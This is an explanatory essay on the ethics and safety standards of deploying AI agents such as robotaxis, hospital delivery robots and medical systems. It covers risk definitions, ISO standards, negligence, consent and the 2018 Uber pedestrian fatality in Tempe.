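# Ethical obligations for deploying AI agents in driving, factories and medicine

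## What makes an agent's failures dangerous, and what a safety standard is

An AI agent is a system that perceives a situation and acts in it, or decides for someone, without a person choosing each step. Companies now use such agents to drive taxis, to move robots among factory workers, and to diagnose patients or renew their prescriptions. An error can injure people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians, factory workers or patients. The ethics of deployment concerns what the developer, which builds the agent, and the deployer, which uses it, owe those people (one company may be both). Some of these obligations are matters of moral argument, but engineers have already written others into safety standards, using terms older than modern machine learning.

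Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, count a robot with arms as an agent if it can pick up objects, open doors or assemble parts without instructions for each step. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, survey newer agents that run on large language models and warn that a minor error in an early step can lead to a high-impact action later, while people check only occasionally. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that systems which only output a recommendation had relatively little potential for harm compared with machines that control the world directly. That distinction is hard to maintain in medicine, because a system whose verdict settles whether someone sees a doctor has in effect decided for that person, and can harm them without controlling any machine.

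A use is safety-critical if a failure in it can kill or injure. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, invented scenarios that fit all three settings:

- **Driving.** A robotaxi company gives its cars software that brakes for a human face near the windscreen. Engineers prove the feature by stepping in front of moving cars. The whole fleet gets the update, and the cars begin to brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements, which causes thousands of collisions.
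- **Industry.** A controller has run reliably in a chemical plant for months. A windstorm disrupts its sensors, it goes on showing "safe", and chlorine gas escapes through vents that the operators left open.
- **Medicine.** A phone app screens for skin cancer. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, it misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of Black patients die.

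In each of these fictional stories, the agent had done well before it failed. The taxi story also shows that a bad update to the agent reaches every car in the fleet at about the same time, whereas a bad driver makes only one car dangerous.

### Hazard, risk and the word "safe"

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Both definitions appear in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, wrote for people who draft standards.

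The TUG is a robot that delivers medicines in hospitals. Its maker, Aethon, says hundreds are in use at over 150 hospitals, according to AAMC's *Robots make rounds*. Staff load the robot, which navigates using dozens of sensors, calls the lift by an electronic signal, and plays the message "Please step aside" when something blocks it. The moving robot is a hazard in every corridor. The risk depends on its weight and speed, how many frail patients share the corridor, and whether they can get out of the way.

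Nobody can reduce that risk to zero, and the engineers' definition of safety does not require it. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". They advise drafters to avoid "safe" as an adjective, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers take the word as a promise. The car industry's term is unreasonable risk, which ISO (2022) defines as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The technical definition therefore includes a moral judgement. An engineer can measure how often the robot bumps into people, but she can't determine by measurement how often is too often. The definition also depends on the assumption that companies have a duty not to impose unreasonable risk on others.

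### Three ways for one robot to do harm

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault, a wrong design choice or a situation the agent could not handle. For example, the hospital robot might round a corner and knock over a patient whose walking frame its sensors missed. Delivery robots in other settings have already hurt people. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) describes the case of a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police report, a Starship robot knocked her down in a garage in 2023 and struck her several times. The Miami Herald reported that a cyclist collided with a delivery robot in October 2025 and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone.

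To find out how often a robot injures people, a tester runs it on ordinary shifts in ordinary corridors and counts the injuries. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 hours without an injury. Even then, the claim applies only to conditions like those she sampled.

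Thirty thousand hours without an incident in hospital corridors are no evidence that an agent is safe in a car park. Developers therefore state the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which they designed the agent. The car industry calls these limits the operational design domain.

An attack, or adversarial failure, is harm that someone causes by deliberately deceiving the agent or taking it over. The TUG robots were vulnerable to such an attack because of flaws in the server that controls them. Two researchers at the security firm Cynerio found the flaws, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published them in *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, allowed an attacker to connect to the server without logging in and take control of the robots. Aethon fixed the flaws in a new software version, and CISA knew of no public exploit aimed at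 them. The US health department, HHS, relayed the warning to the health sector in its *ICS Advisory* (2022).

Ordinary use would almost certainly not have exposed those flaws. Nurses don't send forged commands to the server by accident, so the robots could have worked a million hours with a clean record and remained just as vulnerable to anyone who looked for a way in. Ordinary use also rarely exposes a system to inputs designed to deceive it. Arnold and Toner recall an experiment in which researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs and the best vision systems of the time missed the signs. Almost no stop signs have such stickers, so a system's average performance on stop signs would barely reflect the problem. Security depends on the worst thing an attacker can do, which an accident rate doesn't measure because it averages over what usually happens. Security tests therefore have to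 imitate attackers. In what security teams call red-teaming, skilled people take the time to try to break the system, and the result is judged by how bad their worst finding is and how much effort it took.

Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions in a way the developer could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. ISO (2022) distinguishes two kinds by their effect. Direct misuse helps to set off the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car runs a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the system's behaviour but makes it harder to control or makes the injuries worse, as when a driver falls asleep when he should be supervising or a passenger unbuckles. In the hospital, a porter commits direct misuse if he rests a laundry bag over the robot's front sensor, and a nurse commits indirect misuse if she stops watching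 the robot near a confused patient when the instructions tell her to watch it. Neither means any harm, which matters because ISO's definition excludes deliberate alterations and any use intended to injure.

Misuse is hard to test because people's behaviour depends on the product. ISO notes that misuse can come from overconfidence in a system's performance. Staff who have seen a robot stop for everyone for a year no longer look out for it, so a lower accident rate can lead to more misuse. Behaviour also varies from ward to ward. UW–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010) describes field research on a hospital delivery robot in which workflow and social and emotional factors all affected how people used it. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* summarises the same research and reports that staff on the post-natal unit, where emergencies were rarer and people had fewer competing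 tasks, got on better with the robot and saw it as a useful colleague. A trial with volunteers who have just read the manual would miss these effects, so testers have to observe real staff, on more than one ward, for long enough that the novelty wears off.

### A broken part, and a sound part that misjudges the scene

A robot may accidentally hit a patient because a sensor broke, or because the sensor worked but its software mistook the patient for a shadow. The standards for road vehicles treat these two causes separately.

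ISO 26262 covers the first kind under the name of functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions include short circuits, failed chips and bugs that make a program depart from its design. The standard assumes that the design itself is safe, so a car that does exactly what its makers intended raises no problem. That assumption was reasonable for a brake pedal, but it is much less so for a car that has to work out what is in front of it. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard already quoted, fills this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken.

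One of its examples is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. ISO breaks such a case into steps. A triggering condition (something about the sign from that angle) activates a functional insufficiency, here the poor accuracy of the car's perception. This leads to hazardous behaviour, the sudden braking. Harm follows if the braking puts someone at risk, such as a driver close behind, and nobody regains control in time. The insufficiency can be in performance, as in this case or when a sensor's range is too short, or in the specification, as when the designers never listed an uncommon road sign and the car therefore cannot process it.

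The remedies differ too. A second sensor protects against the failure of the first, but a second copy of the same perception software will misread a sign in the same way as the first copy. The developer has to improve the perception, restrict where the function may operate, or hand control to someone else. Attacks fall outside both standards and are covered by a separate one, ISO/SAE 21434. A car that meets any one of the three standards can still be dangerous in a way that another covers.

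Learned behaviour makes the second kind of accident common. Engineers verify a conventional program by comparing what it does with its specification. Salay and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that the standard relies on specifications at every stage, and that nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian. Developers instead train a network on labelled images. Salay and Czarnecki argued in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is a finite list of cases and a specification must also cover cases that nobody has listed, possibly an infinite number. If the trained network then misses a man carrying a ladder, it has still worked as built, because no design document described him.

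*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that developers cannot simply write the missing specification, because they turn to learning precisely for the problems they cannot specify in detail. They can still narrow the gap, for instance by specifying what the training data must contain and checking that it does.

Learning creates two further problems. The first is distributional shift, in which the agent meets conditions unlike those of its training. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to clean offices and applies the same habits, dangerously, on a factory floor. The second is a badly chosen objective. If the developer rewards a robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective gives it no reason to avoid the vase. A hospital robot whose only measure of success is punctual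 delivery could injure patients for the same reason.

Since those early papers, ISO has added a document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024) and one on automated driving systems (ISO/TS 5083, in 2025). *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites both. ISO 21448 has been due for revision since October 2025. Still, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) repeats the old complaint that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the particular features of learned software.

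### Four forms of standard, and who sets them

A safety standard sets requirements for a product or the company behind it. These requirements can take four forms, any of which could apply to the hospital robot.

The first is a measured outcome, such as no more than one injury in a given number of hours. ISO 21448 allows criteria of this type, such as one accident per given number of kilometres, with the number taken from traffic statistics. The public cares about outcomes, and this kind of standard lets the developer choose how to meet it. But the evidence takes a very long time to gather, as the 30,000 hours show, and if the tests run among the public, strangers bear the risk in the meantime.

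A required behaviour is quicker to check. For example, if a robot must stop when a person stands within a metre of it, an inspector can see in an afternoon whether it does. Arizona's law on delivery robots is loosely of this kind, since it gives them the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians. But like specifications, rules of behaviour cover only the situations their drafters thought of.

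A standard that requires a process regulates how a company works. Under ISO/IEC's guide, the company identifies the product's users and everyone else it affects, identifies the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, and reduces it until it is tolerable. Designers must first change the design to remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A hospital robot that is too light and slow to hurt anyone is therefore better than one that relies on a good bumper, which is better than one that relies on a poster telling patients to keep clear. Following the process does not guarantee a safe result, because a company can complete every step and still misjudge the risk.

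The fourth form requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim ("this robot poses no unreasonable risk to patients on these six wards"), divides it into smaller claims about perception, braking, security and staff behaviour, and attaches evidence to each. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies UL 4600 as the standard for the overall safety case in driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of United Nations rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, and these rules are based on the same idea. Safety cases suit learned systems because they can combine kinds of evidence that would not be enough alone. Their weakness is that the developer usually writes the argument,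 and a fluent one may persuade a reviewer who lacks the time or skill to find a hazard it omits.

Standards bodies write most of the technical documents. At ISO, committees draft them and national member bodies vote on them. A guide like the one on safety aspects needs approval from at least 75% of those voting, which is an odd way to establish "the current values of society". These standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

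Regulators can demand test results or a safety case before a product is sold, and refuse approval without them. But they must decide before anyone knows how the product will perform in use.

Courts act after harm has occurred. The Arizona State employee's case is now before the Maricopa County Superior Court, and KJZZ reports that a jury may decide who is liable for what the robot did. State law requires the robots' operators to carry up to $100,000 in liability insurance.

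## Why releasing an unsafe agent can be wrong

According to ISO, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on society's moral concepts. Philosophers, judges and engineering bodies have proposed several tests, and a developer can pass one and fail another. The tests apply from the day of release, even if nobody has been hurt. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) give the example of a reckless driver who harms nobody but may still have done wrong.

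### Risk without consent

For any risk, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about it, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A solo climber fills all three roles, but with a robotaxi they are split among different people. The company decides how its cars drive. The passenger benefits and is exposed, but she chose the ride, and the company is accountable to her for it. A cyclist on the same street is exposed to the company's decisions without having chosen to be, and can stop the cars only by campaigning for a law against them.

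Their medical example is an AI system that uses a patient's scans to design surgical robot attachments, each for a single operation. A technician then 3D-prints the tool. The patient and the surgeon could both benefit from a better tool or suffer from a bad one, but only the developer decides what kinds of tools the system can design. The technician bears some of the risk of a flawed design, while the developer benefits.

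Douglas and colleagues call such a relationship domination if one party depends on the other's decisions about risk, has less power, and no effective rules limit what the other may do. The remedy is to limit the developer's power, for example through publicly known laws, or duties to reduce the risk and explain decisions to the people exposed. On their account, the robotaxi company dominates other road users because almost nothing except traffic law limits how it exposes them to risk.

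This complaint concerns who decides, and has little to do with how dangerous the cars are. A company that put nearly perfect cars on the streets without asking anyone would still dominate the cyclist, while a company with a worse safety record might not if it worked under a strict licence. The argument therefore supports licences, public hearings and published rules, but it can't establish how safe the cars must be.

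Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would be unworkable, because nobody could drive if drivers needed permission from every pedestrian. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites a more workable condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this condition, since most people who walk also drive, ride or receive deliveries, and they endanger one another in similar ways. A cyclist who never takes a robotaxi benefits from a robotaxi fleet mainly if it makes her street safer. If it makes her street more dangerous and only passengers and shareholders benefit, she has a complaint even if total deaths fall.

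Valid consent is easier to obtain in some settings than in others. A patient can agree to treatment by an agent if someone tells her about it and she has a real alternative. A factory worker's consent to a new robot means less if he would lose his job for refusing.

### How much precaution is enough

Negligence law starts from a duty to take reasonable care towards people one could foreseeably injure. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish reckless breaches of this duty, such as knowingly driving with bad brakes, from negligent ones, such as never having the brakes checked. They conclude that developers must test agents extensively before release, because an agent's behaviour is harder to predict than that of most products. Not knowing what an agent would do therefore doesn't excuse a developer if that ignorance came from a failure to test.

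The best-known formula for how much care is enough comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been on board was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

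B < P × L.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis and can add a sensor for $2,000 per car, or $2 million in all. Its engineers expect the sensor to prevent one death over the life of the fleet. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, spending $2 million avoids an expected loss of $10 million, so under the formula the company is negligent if it leaves the sensor out. A second sensor costs $15,000 per car, or $15 million in all, and would prevent a further 0.75 deaths. That is an expected loss of $7.5 million, less than the sensor's cost, so the company is not negligent under the formula if it leaves the second sensor out. American courts make a related comparison when they decide whether a product's design is defective.

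A developer has to buy a sensor for every car but pays for a software fix roughly once. Suppose the fix costs $1 million and removes a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per car, which is worth $100 per car per year at the same valuation. The formula would not require the fix in a trial fleet of ten cars, where it saves $1,000 a year, but would require it in a fleet of 100,000 cars, where it saves $10 million a year. A developer that was right to tolerate a flaw during a trial may therefore be negligent if it still tolerates the flaw after expanding.

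The formula has weaknesses. It requires a dollar value for a death, and it adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them, so a saving for shareholders can offset a danger to cyclists. With learned agents, nobody may know P, the chance of an accident. If a fix costs $1 million and the accident would cost $10 million, the formula requires the fix when P is above 10%. Engineers who can say only that P is between 2% and 30% can't apply the formula until they narrow the range. If a $100,000 test would narrow it, the test is itself a cheap precaution, and skipping it is hard to defend.

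### What the professional codes require

Engineers also have duties that come with their occupation. Douglas and colleagues call these role responsibilities, and note that professions often write them into codes of conduct. The two most relevant codes are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, and the IEEE, its counterpart for electrical and electronic engineers.

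Under the ACM's code, last revised in 2018, members should avoid harm, repair or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally, and report signs of danger in a system. If their superiors do nothing, members may have to go over their heads. Members should also take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. The IEEE's code requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

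Neither code demands zero risk, which would rule out bridges as well as robotaxis. But unlike Hand's formula, both require engineers to disclose a danger even when disclosure is expensive. This matters because the engineer is often the only person with a good estimate of P. Without it, an executive who approves a release or a regulator who permits one is weighing the cost of precautions against the wrong figure for expected harm.

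However, the codes only weakly constrain companies. They bind individual members, and a member who breaks one risks expulsion from a society that nobody has to join to write software for cars. The ACM's rule on machine learning also leaves a large gap, since a company can follow the instruction to "reassess frequently" while still exposing the public to the risk it is reassessing.

### One design choice, repeated across a fleet

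A developer's choice affects every car in the fleet, as the bad update did in the robotaxi story. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this can change which choice is right.

Thoma imagines a self-driving car on a dual carriageway. A person is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and another car is coming up from behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so an agent that minimises expected deaths would change lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.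 Such people are risk-averse, meaning that they accept a somewhat worse average to avoid the worst outcome.

Now suppose a designer must decide what cars will do in 100,000 such encounters. If the encounters are independent, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%. Staying in lane looked like reasonable caution in one driver, but it will almost certainly kill more people than changing lanes if a designer builds it into a fleet.

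Thoma calls the underlying question the moral proxy problem. An agent that is not morally responsible acts on behalf of some human, and it's often unclear which one. If it stands in for the individual user, it should share her attitude to risk, or at least have a setting for it. If it stands in for the designer or the regulator, it should minimise expected harm. Engineers usually follow the designer's perspective already, because they specify an objective and then program or train the agent to maximise its expected value, but Thoma objects that they rarely notice they have made a choice.

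She finds drawbacks on both sides. If agents follow their users, more people die in total. If they follow designers, companies or governments take over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves, and a passenger may have to live with a death caused by a choice she would never have made. In traffic, following the designer seems better justified, because everyone at risk in the lane example is outside the car, and it's hard to see why the passenger's temperament should determine their chances. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe what could happen if a car followed its user instead. The car serves a man who hates being late, and it calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit gives him the best chance of arriving on time. The case for following the user is stronger when she bears the risk herself, as a patient does when choosing between a safe treatment and a more promising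 one.

The argument for ignoring the spread of outcomes depends on the outcomes being independent. Thoma assumes they are, but they may not be in a fleet running the same software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the perception system misjudges the speed of cars coming from behind, and that the true risk of a fatal crash when changing lanes is then 0.5% instead of 0.1%. In 100,000 encounters, changing lanes now kills about 200 people with 90% probability and about 1,000 with 10% probability. The expected number is 280, still slightly below 300. But caution looked unreasonable because the designer could be almost certain of a better result, and that is no longer true. A developer who doesn't know whether its agents share a flaw has reason to release a few of them first.

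Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a more general case for caution, made by the philosopher Lara Buchak. She holds that when we act on someone else's behalf and don't know how much risk they would accept, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds her back seat belts broken must ask her passengers before driving them anyway, but she needn't ask before stopping to repair the belts and arriving late. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this rule is always right, since one person's caution can deprive another of a benefit. Arriving late is a small loss, but the cautious choice would be harder to identify if the benefit were protection from a fatal crash.

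### The cost of waiting

The best argument for releasing an imperfect agent is that human drivers kill many people, and will continue to do so each year that a safer agent is held back. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves developed this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for RAND, an American research institute. They modelled road deaths under a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They compared these policies across hundreds of possible futures, which varied in how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, among other things. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some futures, the long-term difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

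Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and agents take over a representative tenth of all driving. Human drivers would have caused 4,000 deaths a year in that share. Agents that are 10% safer would cause 3,600, saving 400 lives a year. A developer that held them back for three years to make them nearly perfect would let 1,200 people die who could have lived, when it could have released the agents and sent the improvements to the cars later as updates.

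If the agents are 10% more dangerous than people, the same calculation gives 400 additional deaths a year. The argument can still support release if the agents learn from being on the road. Suppose they improve by ten percentage points a year after release, from 10% more dangerous than people in the first year to equally safe in the second and 30% safer in the fifth. They would cause 400 extra deaths in the first year and save 2,400 lives over the next four, a net saving of 2,000. Whether this justifies the first 400 deaths depends on what would have happened without release. The table compares immediate release with waiting until the agents match human drivers, after which they also improve by ten points a year.

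| How fast the agents improve before release | Lives saved over five years if released at once | Lives saved over five years if released at parity |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as on the road | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Half as fast | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Not at all | 2,000 | 0 |

The early deaths bring no benefit if the agents could learn as much from simulation, test tracks and drives with a trained supervisor as from real service. If they can learn only in real service, waiting leads to more deaths. A developer that justifies early release by what its agents will learn must therefore show how quickly they learn, and that they could not have learned the same things more safely. Kalra and Groves's comparison begins with cars that are already safer than the average driver, so it does not support releasing more dangerous ones in the hope that they improve.

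The case for early release also assumes that the developer knows how safe its agent is. Chance alone makes a count of 400 independent deaths vary by about 20, or 5%, in either direction, so it takes roughly 400 deaths to distinguish a fleet that is 10% safer from one that is only as good. No developer has such a count before release, so it has to infer the risk of death from milder crashes and tests. If its estimate is slightly too optimistic, a release expected to save 400 lives may instead cause 400 more deaths. Early failures can also delay the benefits, because a shocking crash may lead the public to reject later, better agents.

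Even if the estimate of 400 fewer deaths is correct, agents might make some groups less safe. They might prevent 1,000 deaths, mostly among drunk drivers and their passengers, and cause 600 others, mostly of pedestrians whom a human driver would have seen. Under Hansson's condition, those pedestrians have a grievance because the new system makes them less safe in order to protect others. If the risk instead falls for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers alike, each of them has a reason to accept the agents in advance, even though the agents may kill some people who would otherwise have lived. A regulator should therefore ask how the risk changes for each group before relying on the total.

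Some people will still feel that a company kills people by releasing a dangerous agent but only fails to save them by waiting, and that killing is worse. This distinction has some force for a company, which has no general duty to rescue drivers from one another. It has less force for a government, because a government that forbids a safer agent stops other people from preventing deaths. It needs to justify doing that, just as it needs to justify permitting a dangerous agent.

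The strength of the argument also differs between the three settings. In medicine, a patient's only alternative to an agent may be months without a diagnosis, but a trial can often test the agent on a few informed volunteers first. In a factory, the alternative to an unsafe robot is often a fence, which takes up floor space and reduces output but seldom leads to deaths. Waiting then mostly costs money, unless the robot would take over work that is injuring people.

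### Handing the decision to a machine

Some philosophers object to delegating decisions that could put a person's life at risk to an AI agent, even one safer than any human. They think whoever makes such a decision should be able to recognise the person as someone with rights and to care whether the decision is right. Software does neither, even when it follows rules written to protect that person. On this view, putting such software in charge would be wrong in itself, just as it would be wrong to appoint a judge who usually reaches the correct verdict but is indifferent to justice.

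This argument is more persuasive for some decisions than for others. A patient who loses the last intensive-care bed to someone else may reasonably want a person to have weighed her claim. A cyclist gains little from the moral sensitivity of the driver or system that brakes for her, and a drunk or sleeping driver isn't exercising any. If insisting on human drivers causes 400 more deaths a year, the people who would die have rights too, and those rights are the reason to care about moral sensitivity.

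The objection does, however, show that developers can't settle how an agent should behave by recording what good drivers do. Most people think that a driver may swerve to save himself even if this puts two strangers at greater risk, because nobody has to sacrifice his own life for others. It doesn't follow that a company may sell a car that gives its passenger the same priority, or that a government may approve it, since governments have to count every citizen's life equally.

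### Too many hands

Even if a release was wrong, it may be hard to say who did wrong. With a self-driving taxi, for example, one company may train the perception system, another build the car and a third operate the service, while a regulator permits it and a passenger chooses the destination. The agent may then do something none of them intended or specifically foresaw. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield everyone involved from blame, because it obscures the intention and foresight on which the law usually bases fault.

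Developers have less control over a learned system than over a conventional program, as Douglas and colleagues concede, because they can't predict all its outputs. But developers still control the training data, the restrictions on what the agent may do and the conditions under which it operates. Douglas and colleagues also distinguish being accountable from being blameworthy. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, its developer must explain why. The developer deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and did not use effective means of reducing the risk. An inquiry can therefore begin with the developer before anyone knows whether the developer was at fault.

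Developers can have a duty of care without being able to foresee the exact accident. Any engineer in the field knows that perception systems miss unusual shapes, even though none could predict that a particular car will fail to recognise a particular man carrying a ladder. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeability at this general level can establish a duty of care, but adds that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

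The law already has tools for that division. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering its autonomous operation as a complete defence. Yao points to older rules on joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution. Suppose a court awards an injured cyclist $1 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the taxi operator 30% and a sensor maker 10%. Where joint and several liability applies, the cyclist can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company, rather than the cyclist, then has to recover the others' shares. Victims can also receive compensation without anyone being blamed, for instance from an insurance fund paid for by everyone who profits from the agents, although victims often want an admission of fault as well as money.

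Proving fault is also difficult, but developers can partly address this when they design the agent. Yao would require tamper-evident logs and let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing. He would also have agents ask for confirmation before any irreversible or high-risk step, which is more practical for an agent that prescribes drugs than for one that has half a second to brake. Mukherjee and Chang propose using how the agent pursued its goals, what it predicted and what safeguards it had as evidence of what the humans behind it intended, could foresee and took care to prevent.

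Thoma raises the most difficult challenge to shared responsibility. If designers choose the policy that saves the most lives across the fleet, she thinks it unfair to hold one passenger responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the designers' perspective. It would be equally unfair to blame designers for the higher death toll of a fleet that faithfully reflects its users' caution. Responsibility should therefore follow control over the particular decision. The passenger is responsible for riding without a seat belt, the operator for sending cars out with dirty sensors, and the developer for how the car chooses between lanes. Blame also does not shrink as more people share it. If a developer and an operator both knew of a lethal fault and either could have stopped the cars, each is fully to blame for not doing so.

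### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Much of the disagreement about release comes from people comparing the agent with different alternatives. Imagine that on certain roads an average human driver causes 10 deaths per billion kilometres, a careful and sober one causes 6, and a new robotaxi causes 8. Adding an affordable sensor would reduce the robotaxi's figure to 5.

"Unsafe" can mean worse than no agent at all, which depends on what people would do without the agent. The robotaxi lowers the number of deaths if it replaces journeys by average human drivers. But it adds to the danger if it replaces journeys on a bus system that causes 1 death for the same amount of travel, or leads people to make journeys they would not have made. In medicine, the alternative may be a good doctor for one patient and no treatment for another, so the same agent can be safe to offer in one town and unsafe in the next.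 Hansson's condition requires comparing the agent with these alternatives separately for each group exposed.

"Unsafe" can also mean worse than an average human. Kalra and Groves make this comparison, and it fits a calculation of total deaths. The robotaxi is safe by this standard. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and we don't accept their driving merely because it contributes to the average. Someone whose sister was killed by a robotaxi would find little comfort in hearing that a drunk driver might also have hit her.

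A stricter baseline is the good human driver, and the robotaxi fails it, with 8 deaths to the good driver's 6. The argument for this baseline is that we already expect drivers to be sober and attentive, so a company that offers to replace them should meet the same expectation. One objection is that passengers can't count on getting a good driver. If a city bans robotaxis until they match good drivers, average drivers will make most of the journeys in the meantime, and more people will die.

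Finally, an agent can be unsafe because its developer could feasibly have made it safer. On one account, Hand's formula, a precaution is feasible if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By this measure the robotaxi is unsafe even though it is safer than the average driver, because an affordable sensor would have reduced its death rate from 8 to 5. The argument about waiting doesn't justify leaving the sensor out, because it only compares releasing the agent with holding it back, and the developer could have released it with the sensor. If fitting the sensor would take a year, the lives lost during that year count against the delay, and the developer may do better to release now and fit it as soon as possible. If the sensor was already available and the company left it out to save money, the lives the robotaxi saves elsewhere don't justify the deaths the sensor would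 have prevented.

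## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, paid by Uber to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had made several design choices, most of them for technical reasons, that together made Herzberg's safety depend on Vasquez's attention.

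### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a mapped test route and was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the road from left to right, at a place with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her when she was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

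| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
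| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If a classification lasted a little longer, the software applied the typical goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last 1.5 seconds, none of these predictions put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

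Classifying Herzberg correctly might not have been enough. Uber had not programmed the software to consider that pedestrians away from a marked crossing might intend to cross the road. The software could still infer a crossing path from a person's measured movement, but only if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. In the terms that ISO 21448 introduced four years later, nothing had broken, and the insufficiency was partly in the specification.

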